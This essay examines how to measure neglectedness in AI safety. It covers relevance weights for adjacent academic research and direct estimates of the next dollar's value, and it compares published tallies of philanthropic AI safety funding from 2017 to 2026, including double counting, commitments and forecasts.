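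Citations are easier to collect than judgments of relevance and quality, but they mostly show how useful a paper was to its own field, because most of them come from that field. For example, explainability research tries to give reasons for a model's outputs. A commenter on Leech's post who helped to bring AI models into hospital radiology believed that more than 90% of this research had very little value for understanding how models work internally, and therefore no relevance to existential safety. He also said that the number of papers was growing exponentially. If he was right, a citation count would give a large weight to work that deserves almost none. An analyst could instead measure how often dedicated safety papers cite outside research, but this would not distinguish a standard tool that everyone mentions from an idea that made the work possible.

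Reviews of past contributions are probably the best basis for the weights, because they cover what the research achieved. When Buck proposed comparing total contributions, Leech asked whether anybody had reviewed them for alignment. Arb Research, Leech's research group, has since produced annual reviews of technical AI safety. Its review of 2025 sorts about 800 links by research agenda. For many agendas, it also includes a theory of how the work might reduce risk and a list of critiques. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and left out misuse, policy and general evaluations of capabilities. Somebody could derive weights from the review, but it doesn't rate how much each contribution was worth.

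Those ratings could change the total a lot, as one entry shows. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs. Most large AI companies do this as part of product development. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in all of technical AI safety. If that count excludes the people Arb lists under iterative alignment, adding them at full weight would nearly double the total, while adding them at a weight of 20% would increase it by about a sixth.

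The July 2026 post contains an estimate of the field's size that allows for adjacent research. Its author describes the estimate as "very old work", which SoGive, an organisation that assesses grants, commissioned years earlier. *Thresholds* puts the AI safety community at 300 to 10,000 people. The upper end is so high partly because some research applies to AI safety without going by that name. The author combines this range with $70,000 to $150,000 per person a year, careers of three to seven years so far, and a reduction in existential risk of 0.01% to 2%. The resulting cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

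The range of community sizes alone covers a factor of 33, or three points on the neglectedness scale. Everyone in the count has the same cost, with no separate weights, and uncertainty about adjacent researchers only widens the range. If 10,000 people is the right number because it includes adjacent researchers, the reduction in risk must include what those researchers achieved. An analyst who used the larger headcount but counted only the achievements of dedicated safety researchers would make safety research look far too expensive. SoGive noted that it suspected the community might be smaller than the range suggests.

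### Differences between researchers

Most of these calculations treat researchers within a group as interchangeable. Leech listed this among his caveats, noting that intellectual impact isn't proportional to the number of people and that some universities suit safety work much better than others. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post, argues that the field should become a respected academic discipline. One commenter said that a few exceptional researchers with a deep understanding of alignment would achieve more than many who were merely very good. The post's author replied that academia could help find such people. Another participant thought academia and industry could keep advancing with many mediocre people, whereas the dedicated community relied on a few exceptional ones and would do badly if it tried to grow the same way.

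Unequal productivity affects the weights as well as the total. Suppose 10 of the 110 dedicated researchers are each ten times as productive as the other 100. The 110 then do the work of 200 typical researchers. If a relevant academic is worth 20% of a *typical* dedicated researcher, the 855 academics add the equivalent of 171 more, or 46% of the combined total. If the academic is worth 20% of the *average* dedicated researcher, who is 1.8 times as productive as the typical one, the academics' share is 61%. An expert asked to compare "an academic" with "a safety researcher" could be thinking of either the typical or the average safety researcher.

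Academic contributions may be even more uneven. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post, expected most academic safety research to deal with near-term problems and some of it to speed up capabilities by accident. Yet he thought 0.05% of it might prove absolutely critical because academia is so large. In the illustration, 0.05% of the 8,550 academics who do work related to short-term safety is about four people. If these four alone accounted for academia's contribution, equivalent to 171 dedicated researchers, each would have to contribute as much as about 40 of those researchers. That is possible in research, but such concentration makes an average weight a poor guide to what academia will produce in any given year. The commenter also wanted better ways to find the few crucial papers, since a result that nobody in the dedicated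 field notices may do little good.

### Does outside research replace dedicated work or make it more valuable?

Using a weighted total means assuming that direct and indirect work are substitutes, so more of either uses up opportunities and makes the next dollar spent on direct work less valuable. If they are complements, useful outside research makes that dollar more valuable, but adding the research to the total lowers the estimate of the dollar's value.

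In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, doubling the outside work cut the value of the next direct dollar by almost half. Suppose instead that progress is proportional to √(D × I), where D is direct effort and I is indirect effort, so that neither achieves anything without the other. Doubling the outside work then raises the value of the next direct dollar by 41%. Both models are simplifications, but they show that both the sign and the size of the adjustment are uncertain.

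The comments on Leech's post include an example of complementary work. Formal methods are techniques for proving that a program meets a specification. A commenter argued that they can't yet do much for AI safety because nobody has written a specification for properties such as "doesn't manipulate us". Dedicated researchers would have to write one first. If they succeeded, AI safety could draw on the whole existing field of formal methods, so the size of that field is a reason to fund those researchers.

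A participant in the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety* proposed a similar division of labour, in which the dedicated community would define problems and benchmarks and academics would solve them. His model was ImageNet, a shared image-recognition test on which AlexNet, a neural network from a university group, made a breakthrough. Another commenter doubted that academics were better at solving well-defined problems. He said that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations of neural networks, had been well defined for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate amount of the progress. The reply was that academics had produced the most important advances in interpretability more broadly, such as SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining individual predictions. Both may be right,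 in which case whether academics did better depends on how narrowly one defines the problem.

Complementarity also matters between parts of the same problem. A commenter on Leech's post noted that neglecting one approach is fine if another can replace it, but that alignment and robustness are probably both necessary. Suppose that, of the weighted total of 281 researchers, 271 work on one necessary part and 10 on another. The total scores 7.1, but the part with 10 researchers scores 10 and may be limiting progress across the whole field. Leech agreed that the field still needed direct work.

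Even where outside research is a substitute, its weight may fall as the outside field grows. Another commenter on Leech's post suggested separating work that improves the wider field from work on the problem itself. He argued that a growing field branches in more directions, so a smaller share of each additional year of work reaches any problem outside its main interests. He expected that past AI research had contributed significantly to alignment, but that future research should count for less and less unless alignment became one of the field's priorities. If he is right, an average weight based on past contributions would overstate what the next thousand academics will add.

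Alignment may be becoming such a priority. Leech predicted in 2020 that academia would do more safety research and might eventually dwarf the dedicated field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety research is gaining ground in ordinary computer science departments, and quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calling it a "super, super hot topic". New academics who deliberately choose safety count as direct effort and should get a much higher weight than the academics in Leech's model. Part of the growth in a weighted total would then come from people switching to direct effort.

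Funders can use the distinction between substitutes and complements when choosing projects. The commenter who expected 0.05% of academic safety research to be critical also advised effective altruism donors not to fund projects that would probably win an ordinary academic grant, and to look for ones that mainstream funders consider "uncool". This advice makes sense where academic research replaces what the donor would fund. Where the research supplies tools, trained people or partial results that a dedicated team could build on, an analyst should leave it out of the total and raise the solvability estimate instead.

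## The case for judging the next dollar directly instead of totalling resources

Relevance weights serve only to help estimate what additional resources would achieve, and some critics would rather estimate that directly. They ask what the next $1 million would buy and how much good it would do, and treat the total of existing resources as a rough clue at most.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes three things that people mean when they call a problem neglected:

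- Additional resources would allow more promising interventions to go ahead.
- The person judging the problem cares about it much more than the rest of society does.
- Few people or dollars currently go to the problem.

The first meaning is close to an expected value calculation, and it is the one that matters. The other two are useful only as evidence for the first, but Oesterheld expects most people to rely on them because they are easier to measure. A resource total measures the third meaning. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* explains that this total shows where a problem is on its returns curve, which relates resources to progress. An analyst also needs to know how steep the curve is there, and Oesterheld argues that the curves differ in both scale and shape.

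### Equal totals can hide different returns

Suppose two problems are equally bad and each gets $100 million a year, so both have a neglectedness score of 6. For Problem A, the first $50 million a year solves half the problem, and each further $100 million solves only another 1%. For Problem B, every $10 million a year solves 5% of the problem until spending reaches $150 million, after which each further $100 million solves only another 1%.

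| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Current resources | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share solved so far | 50.5% | 50% |
| Share solved by the next $10 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share solved by the next $100 million | 1% | 25.5% |

The problems look alike in size, funding and even past progress, yet the next dollar does 50 times as much good for Problem B. The 80,000 Hours formula can capture most of this difference through solvability, which would score 4 for A and 6.8 for B. But to assign those scores, an evaluator has to estimate what another $100 million would achieve for each problem. That is already a direct estimate, and the evaluator has used the total only to set the size of the hypothetical increase. An evaluator who can't make that estimate and gives both problems the same solvability score will rank them as equal.

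A logarithmic curve can't represent this difference. If an analyst stretches k × log R sideways so it flattens at ten times the spending, the curve only shifts down, and the next dollar is still worth k/R. The analyst could choose a larger k for Problem B, but that would make every dollar more valuable, even the first. *Against neglectedness* argues that returns should diminish more slowly for problems that need more work, because they contain more tasks at each level of difficulty. Its example is robust global governance, which takes far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease.

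Grantmakers model returns with different curves for different kinds of giving. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it modelled returns at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a parameter η of 0.375. It has also said that it thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. The value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/R^η, where R is the amount of resources, and the logarithmic case is η = 1. With η at 0.375, multiplying resources by ten divides the value of the next dollar by 2.4, compared with 10 in the logarithmic case. For such a problem, the standard scoring table would therefore take off two points when the correct deduction is 0.75.

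Returns can also rise. *Against neglectedness* points out that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone knows which opportunities are easy, and that new technology creates opportunities that earlier workers didn't have. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, also questions the assumption of diminishing returns. Another EA Forum post, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, gives an economic reason why a charity's returns may still be rising. A firm with increasing returns can expand, undercut its rivals and keep growing until its returns stop rising. A charity with increasing returns may stay small, because many donors won't notice that it could do more good per dollar if it grew.

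The evidence on research is hard to interpret because the shape of the curve depends on how one measures progress. In the comments on that post, its author gives the example of computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. But each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Before using such data to justify a curve, an analyst has to decide whether the good done depends on doublings or on absolute increases.

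### What other people's spending reveals

A large total can be a sign that a problem deserves the money. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor* models the benefit from a cause as (p + u) × ln r, where r is what others spend on it, p is the importance and tractability the analyst can see, and u is the part the analyst can't see. The next dollar is therefore worth (p + u)/r. If other funders choose at random, r gives no information about u, and dividing by r works as intended. But funders who know something about u will give more where it is high, so a large r suggests a large u, which offsets at least some of the effect of dividing by r.

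In the extreme case, all other funders share the analyst's values and have good information. They move money to wherever it does the most good until the next dollar does equally well in every cause they fund. A cause with $1 billion then offers the same return as one with $10 million, although their neglectedness scores are 4 and 8. Causes with no money are the worst choices. To rate the two funded causes equally, an evaluator would have to score the $1 billion cause four points higher on scale and solvability combined. The post notes that 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same solvability score to every problem, so neglectedness has a large effect on the ranking.

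Real funders fall somewhere between random and perfectly informed, so a total is usually some evidence of the next dollar's value, but weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The post recommends looking for causes that are neglected for reasons other than low impact, for example because most people care less about the beneficiaries than the analyst does. This kind of neglect is close to Oesterheld's second meaning, and in the model it predicts the value of the next dollar better than the total does.

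### Neglected solutions inside crowded problems

Totals also mislead when much of the money goes to solutions that don't work well. In a March 2025 post in *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of short posts, tlevin argued that it isn't clear how to weigh resources if they are often spent inefficiently, and that judging the next dollar may be easier than estimating both the total and the effect of doubling it. The world spends over $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design. US politics is also crowded, but according to tlevin, effective altruists found valuable work to do there in polling and message-testing.

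*Against neglectedness* gives an example from animal welfare. Of 76 UK animal charities listed on Wikipedia, its author counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming. He expected most effective altruists to consider factory farming by far the most important near-term issue in the area, but the combined budget of all 76 charities would be a poor guide to how neglected it is. He also points out that some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it. Even if the two sides cancelled each other out exactly, their spending would make climate change look less neglected.

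*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring the resources that go to each solution. It notes that 80,000 Hours already did this when it gave mass immunisation of children as an example of something governments and foundations pursue vigorously, since the problem is disease and immunisation is one solution to it. In the post's own example, hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction goes to work on reducing the harm afterwards, such as ALLFED's research on food sources that don't need sunlight. A donor who looked only at the larger figure could easily miss this work.

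The post's other example was weaker. The example was that only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests, but a commenter replied that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. People can misjudge how neglected a solution is, just as they can with a problem, and there are many more solutions than problems to check.

Another commenter warned that people may have had a good reason to pass over a neglected solution in a crowded field. He worked with aptamers, molecules that can recognise other molecules. A company that makes aptamer biosensors has almost no competition from similar companies, but it faces massive competition from all the companies that sell laboratory tests. The wider count is the relevant one because customers choose among all the tests.

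Some of tlevin's critics replied that the real mistake is drawing the boundary too widely. Michael Dickens said he couldn't think of any good intervention that wasn't neglected. He compared citing the whole science budget to claiming that shrimp welfare isn't neglected because animal shelters get a lot of money. A narrower boundary preserves neglectedness as a concept but loses much of the practical advantage of a total. An analyst must already have looked at the solutions to know that they should count spending on food after a nuclear war rather than on nuclear risk in general, and by then they have done a good part of the work for a direct estimate.

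### How to estimate the next dollar

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe and then criticise a simple procedure that evaluators of aid charities use. The evaluator divides a programme's total benefits by its total costs to get the average return. With figures for several periods, they can instead divide the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs to get the return on the most recent dollars. They then predict that the next dollars will bring about the same return, up to the amount the charity can use.

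Donors ultimately want to know the value of the next dollar, so estimating scale, solvability and neglectedness separately would only add work and chances for error. An evaluator who judges the next dollar directly doesn't need to know how large the whole problem is or assume that returns diminish in any particular way. They also don't need to know what the rest of the world spends on the problem, because past results already reflect other people's work.

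A rough lower bound may still be possible without programme records. The development economist Lant Pritchett compared an anti-poverty programme that returned about $1.72 per dollar with research and advocacy for economic growth. He assumed 40,000 economists at $150,000 each, or $6 billion a year and $300 billion over fifty years. China's change of economic strategy produced an estimated $14 trillion in additional output. If those economists raised the probability of that change by four percentage points, they did more good per dollar than the anti-poverty programme.

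Pritchett doesn't ask how neglected growth research is, but his figure is an average for a whole profession over half a century, and one more economist today could achieve much less. He also had to decide whom to count when he divided by the profession's entire cost.

### What totals are still good for

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) formula itself survives most of these objections. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft defence, says that many critics are attacking less formal versions. If the evaluator knows the correct solvability for each problem, the product is right whatever the shape of the curve. The practical question is when a total helps people who don't know the solvability.

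Totalling resources takes little effort, which matters most at the start of a search. Even tlevin accepts that neglectedness may be useful for scanning thousands of potential causes. In the same discussion, David Moss argued that broad heuristics are most appropriate when the evaluator treats the work inside a cause as a black box. For malaria as a whole, it helps to ask whether all the necessary resources are already in place. For a particular delivery of bed nets, the evaluator can ask directly whether somebody else would have provided them. Few people could say what $1,000 would achieve in technical AI safety, but some might have a view on what doubling the number of researchers would achieve. Converting that view into a value per dollar requires an estimate of the total resources.

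Totalling resources can also expose wishful estimates. Suppose a team claims $1 million will solve 1% of a problem that already gets $100 million a year for similar work. If the existing money were equally effective, it would solve the whole problem within a year. The team may have found a much better approach, but it has to explain why its approach is better. This check isn't perfect, because low totals encourage their own kind of wishful thinking. David Althaus wrote in reply to tlevin that neglected topics tend to be intellectually interesting, and that he had probably spent too much time on some of them, such as the idea of creating universes in a laboratory.

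People planning careers have another reason to think about whole problems. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions* pointed out that someone can aim to work on a cause in five, ten or even twenty years, whereas the most effective solutions usually change too much in that time. Direct estimates are better suited to a donor deciding on this year's grants.

### What others will fund still matters

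Estimating directly what the next dollar would achieve avoids several accounting questions. The analyst doesn't need to weight every academic by relevance, convert staff into dollars, or decide whether a company's safety team counts. Double counting in pooled funds matters only if it affects a forecast of who will pay for the project being considered.

That forecast can't be avoided. Karthik Tadepalli asked tlevin to imagine that many think tanks already planned to do polling on AI safety and had plenty of willing funders. The polling would be important and tractable, but it would happen anyway, so another donor would add little. Another participant raised the related question of whether someone else would solve the problem, and tlevin conceded that this seemed "quite relevant".

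Suppose a project would do 100 units of good, and there is a 70% chance another funder would pay for it if the donor doesn't. If the donor pays, that funder would spend the money on something else worth 40 units. The donor's contribution is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 units. If the other funder's alternative is worthless, the contribution is worth only 30. Both figures depend on the plans of a few potential funders, and the world's total spending on the problem could be almost any size without changing them.

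Budolfson and Spears treat the effect of a donation as the product of three factors: good done per unit of a charity's activity, activity per dollar of its budget, and change in its budget per dollar donated. Any of these could be zero, and the last is the easiest to overlook. If a large funder always tops a charity up to a fixed budget, a small donation leaves the budget unchanged, even if the charity ranks first on the other two factors.

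For some problems, judging the next dollar still requires counting everyone's contributions. Côté and Steuwer criticise the standard procedure because it assumes that benefits grow smoothly with spending. In their example, a farmer needs two people to lift a heavy rock. If she judged by what the first person could lift alone, she would never hire anyone. Footbinding in China had a similar threshold. It lasted for a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Returns measured shortly before that point would have made a campaign against it look like a waste of money.

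Suppose a campaign achieves nothing until it has raised $100 million. Another $1 million does no good if other people will give $40 million in total, but it is decisive if they will give $99 million. An analyst who has no idea where the threshold is can treat each dollar as equally likely to be decisive, which makes returns constant instead of diminishing. *Against neglectedness* reaches a similar conclusion about breakthroughs such as new vaccines, where nearly all the value comes at the end. In principle, Côté and Steuwer would solve the problem with the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. They think this requires far more information than anyone has about aid programmes, since the analyst would need to know what each possible group of contributors could achieve together.

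## Which philanthropic money counts: estimates from 2017 to 2026

A donor who directly estimates what the next dollar would achieve must forecast what other funders will pay for, and a donor who uses the neglectedness formula needs their total spending. For AI safety, both usually start from published tallies of philanthropic grants, which have risen from about $9 million for 2017 to a forecast of well over $1 billion for 2026. Funding has certainly grown, but the rules for what to count changed with almost every new tally, so dividing one figure by another gives a misleading growth rate.

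Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated that the field received about $6.6 million in 2016 and put the 2017 total at about $9 million, which was largely a forecast because the article appeared that February. Neither figure was purely philanthropic, because he included two company laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, along with non-profits and universities. He chose to measure funding because it is "a little more objective and easier to assess" than research output or headcount, although he said those may matter more (republished in AI Impacts, 2017). He also warned that money could exaggerate the field's growth, because several researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to companies with higher salaries, which raised spending without necessarily producing more research.

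80,000 Hours later estimated that the effective altruism community spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The fourfold increase from the 2017 total is not a reliable measure of growth, because the 2017 total includes companies while the 2019 figure covers a single community of donors.

A tally of 2024 funding for research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, updated in January 2025, came to $111.2 million. It excluded work on near-term concerns such as privacy and fairness. Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, supplied $13.2 million. The tally also included $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI and $3 million from a fund set up by AI companies. Without those three items, the total was $88.3 million.

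Later figures suggest that the 2024 tally was much too low. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, more than the whole tally for that year. SFF now reports giving $41 million in 2024, while the tally found $19.9 million and assigned two-thirds of it to AI. Using $168 million for Coefficient and two-thirds of the $41 million for SFF raises the 2024 total to about $230 million. Part of the increase comes from a wider definition, since Coefficient counts fieldbuilding and security as well as research.

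*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) implies an even higher figure. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which would put the AI total at $450–750 million. Coefficient itself gave $168 million, so other donors would have had to give well over half the total. But the same article describes funding as concentrated in Coefficient and its main partner, so the multiple of 20 was probably a loose estimate.

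### The current figures

The main source for current giving is the funder bulletin that Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. It gives no overall total, but its rows for thirteen funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Year | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Non-profits, universities and company laboratories |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist donors |
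| 2024 | $111.2 million | Eight named sources, including a US government agency and OpenAI, plus a small allowance for others |
| 2025 | $566 million | Funders in Manifund's bulletin, with overlaps |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Forecasts in the same bulletin, with overlaps |

Much of the table's apparent fivefold growth in funding between 2024 and 2025 comes from money that the 2024 tally missed. For example, that tally had no rows for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, or for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit. Manifund credits these two with $90 million in 2025. Coefficient's own figures, which use the same description for both years, show its giving roughly doubling, from $168 million to $351 million.

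The bulletin also undercounts some funders and overcounts another. It leaves the 2025 cell blank for the Astralis Foundation, although Astralis deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It omits the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and made $7.08 million of grants in 2025. It counts all $35 million from SFF, although only about $29 million of that went to AI.

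### Three totals for one funder

Coefficient supplies 72% of Manifund's 2025 total, so the counting rule matters most for its grants. Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants for that year, worth $324.3 million, while Coefficient's own statement gives $351 million. Manifund uses $409 million because it adds 43 grants, worth $85.0 million, from the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

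The $324.3 million leaves out grants that Coefficient hasn't published, while the $409 million probably includes some work on other risks. The $351 million is the best of the three because it comes from people who can see all the records, but it isn't entirely clear what it covers. Coefficient describes it as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and doesn't mention governance. Yet Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job notice, credits the AI governance team with over $140 million in 2025. The technical team also granted over $140 million. If the $351 million includes both, at most about $70 million remains for everything else, which is plausible. If it excludes governance, the real total is above $490 million.

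The same method can give different totals on different days. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, which lowered the sum for the two funds by $12 million. Nobody had given or withdrawn any money. Manifund suspects that Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

The $1 billion that Manifund enters for 2026 has a similar problem. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, and the job notice likewise gave an expected figure of around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. But Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance team, expected about $1 billion for AI alone from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, plus more from other donors (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). In September, Coefficient Giving said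 it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI work and separately reported more than $150 million for biosecurity. This statement is the latest and most specific, so $1 billion looks reasonable for AI alone. If the $1 billion included biosecurity, the AI share would be at most $850 million.

### Money that appears twice

Some funders on Manifund's list give money to others on it. To count each dollar once, an analyst can add up what all the funders gave and subtract what they gave to each other. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled fund for urgent grants, gave an estimated $15 million in 2025, and donors gave $5.9 million through Manifund's platform. But AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants on that platform, so their combined total is $19.15 million instead of $20.9 million.

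The 2026 rows overlap in more places:

- The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August with about $3.7 million left. It is spending most of this through Lightcone Commons, a scheme in which evaluators advise several donors at once. The money seems to count both there and in the row for the fund's successor.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Manifund expects to grant $11 million, received $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient.
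- Moskovitz is funding $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

If Coefficient's $1 billion included all the funding from Moskovitz, these overlaps and AISTOF's grants through Manifund would come to about $50 million, or less than 3% of the 2026 total. Manifund is probably right that regranting doesn't change the total much.

Advice could cause more double counting than regranting does. Advisers report how much money they "directed", and two of them can claim credit for the same gift. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient also introduces donors to funds run by Longview and AISTOF. In the worst case, Coefficient's figure includes all $75 million that Manifund lists for those two in 2025, and the total would fall from $566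 million to $491 million. The true overlap is probably much smaller, but we can't properly correct for it using public records.

A dollar can also count towards two different problems. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. By default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy funding stays independent of any financial interest. It expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The cash pays for work at the company, and the shares may later pay for bed nets. Counting the investment under AI safety and the donated shares under malaria gives a correct total for each problem, but adding the two overstates what Coefficient spent.

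### Money that can't reach every project

Adding all funders' money into one total ignores that some organisations can't use Good Ventures' money or don't want to depend on it. Coefficient Giving cites conservative policy groups, which benefit from having identifiably conservative donors. Other organisations want less than half of their income to come from any single source. Coefficient therefore says it can usually point outside donors to projects that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient has an interest in saying this because it wants to attract such donors, but the mechanism is credible.

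For a group that can't accept Coefficient's grants, the relevant 2025 total is closer to $157 million than to $566 million. If a group wants at least half its income from other sources, a dollar from a new donor can let it accept another from Good Ventures. A large total is then partly a reason to give, as with the complementary research in the discussion of relevance weights.

### Promised, paid and published

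Most of these figures are commitments, meaning money that a funder has agreed to pay, and payments can lag far behind. Manifund expects $250 million for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. It cites an Inside Philanthropy report that, by late September, the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. If the same ratio held for its AI safety grants, the foundation would have paid out less than $70 million of the $250 million by then.

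Multi-year grants widen the gap. Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, covers three years. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over "three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year. This hardly matters when giving is stable, because payments on old grants make up for the unpaid part of new ones, but it matters a lot when giving grows quickly. If all of Coefficient's AI grants were spread equally over three years, starting in the year of the award, its commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026 would pay for about $506 million of work in 2026, half the headline figure. With two-year grants, they would pay for about $675 million.

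Renewals can also be hard to count. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports a $36 million grant from Coefficient to Redwood Research in November 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient announced a renewal of more than $70 million over two years. It is unclear whether the new sum includes any of the old one, so adding them may count some money twice.

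Forecasts have missed in both directions:

- SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round. It announced $64.58 million in September and had revised this down to $63.13 million by mid-October. One of the three tracks received $31.22 million against an estimate of $2–4 million.
- Lightcone Commons expected $15–25 million for its first round, then about $50 million, and now about $45 million.
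- The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had materialised.
- Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million aim for 2026, and a later job notice said only that giving would be "substantially bigger" than in 2025. Manifund still uses the $200 million.

Databases understate the most recent year because funders publish late. By mid-October 2026, Coefficient's two funds listed $287 million of grants for the year, although Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants included the Redwood grant and Coefficient's largest ever grant for AI safety, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) similarly argued that the 2025 data on effective altruist funding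 mostly reflected when organisations published their grants and couldn't support a view about trends.

Older data have gaps too. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database omits about $4.9 million of its $35.5 million in lifetime grants. Manifund (2026) tries to fill such gaps with Trace, a database that combines funders' lists, US tax filings and recipients' announcements. Where a funder reports nothing, Trace uses a lump estimate. It itemises only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to AISTOF. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that these labels may be wrong. Trace listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding soon after its launch in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Only some of the increase was new giving, so treating it all as new would greatly exaggerate growth over those three months.

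### Counting from the recipient's side

An analyst can avoid most of the regranting problem by adding up what organisations spend on the work itself, because that total doesn't depend on how many intermediaries handled the money. FAR.AI's announcement of over $30 million in commitments shows both the appeal and the difficulties of this method. Besides Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, FAR.AI's supporters include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies created.

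Coefficient has also funded CSET. If CSET passed some of that money on to FAR.AI, it could appear in Coefficient's grants, in CSET's grants and in FAR.AI's total. Counting only FAR.AI's total avoids this duplication and includes money from CSET and the AI Safety Fund, neither of which has a row in Manifund's table. But a purely philanthropic figure would require subtracting the companies' share, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* doesn't break the total down by funder.

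Recipients' plans help to show how long such commitments might last. FAR.AI intended to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers over the following year, start a governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. Spending all the money on 30 researchers in one year would come to $1 million each, which suggests that it covers a longer period, a lot of other work, or both. Annual accounts would show how the spending was divided between years and activities.

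The main weakness of recipient-side counts is that they require finding every recipient. BlueDot alone had made 1,276 grants by November 2026. Of these, 1,181 were "rapid grants" for small projects, events and similar work, averaging about $3,000 each. Recipients of such small sums are unlikely to publish accounts. The best approach is probably to use recipients' spending for large organisations and funders' records for individuals, while checking that no grant is counted twice.

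### Money that nobody has spent yet

Annual totals leave out the largest sums. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $180 billion at one 2026 valuation. The seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by the two companies would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. A neglectedness estimate that ignores this money may soon be out of date, but including it may overstate a field's funding, because the money may never reach that field.

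One reason to leave out unspent money is that returns diminish as work gets done, and this money hasn't yet funded any. The pledges also aren't legally binding, and the value of the shares may fall. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It closed in November when the exchange went bankrupt, and many recipients had to return money. Some of the unspent money is also meant for causes other than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include curing diseases and supporting civil society, and even its AI programme covers subjects such as the effect of AI on young people.

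Money may also go unspent because nobody has time to decide where it should go. Muehlhauser argues that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have moved usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations he thought could each absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups with funding gaps were waiting to be investigated, some wanted other donors, and some could use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. The first group supports his claim about staff, while the last suggests that Coefficient's standard also limits how much it gives.

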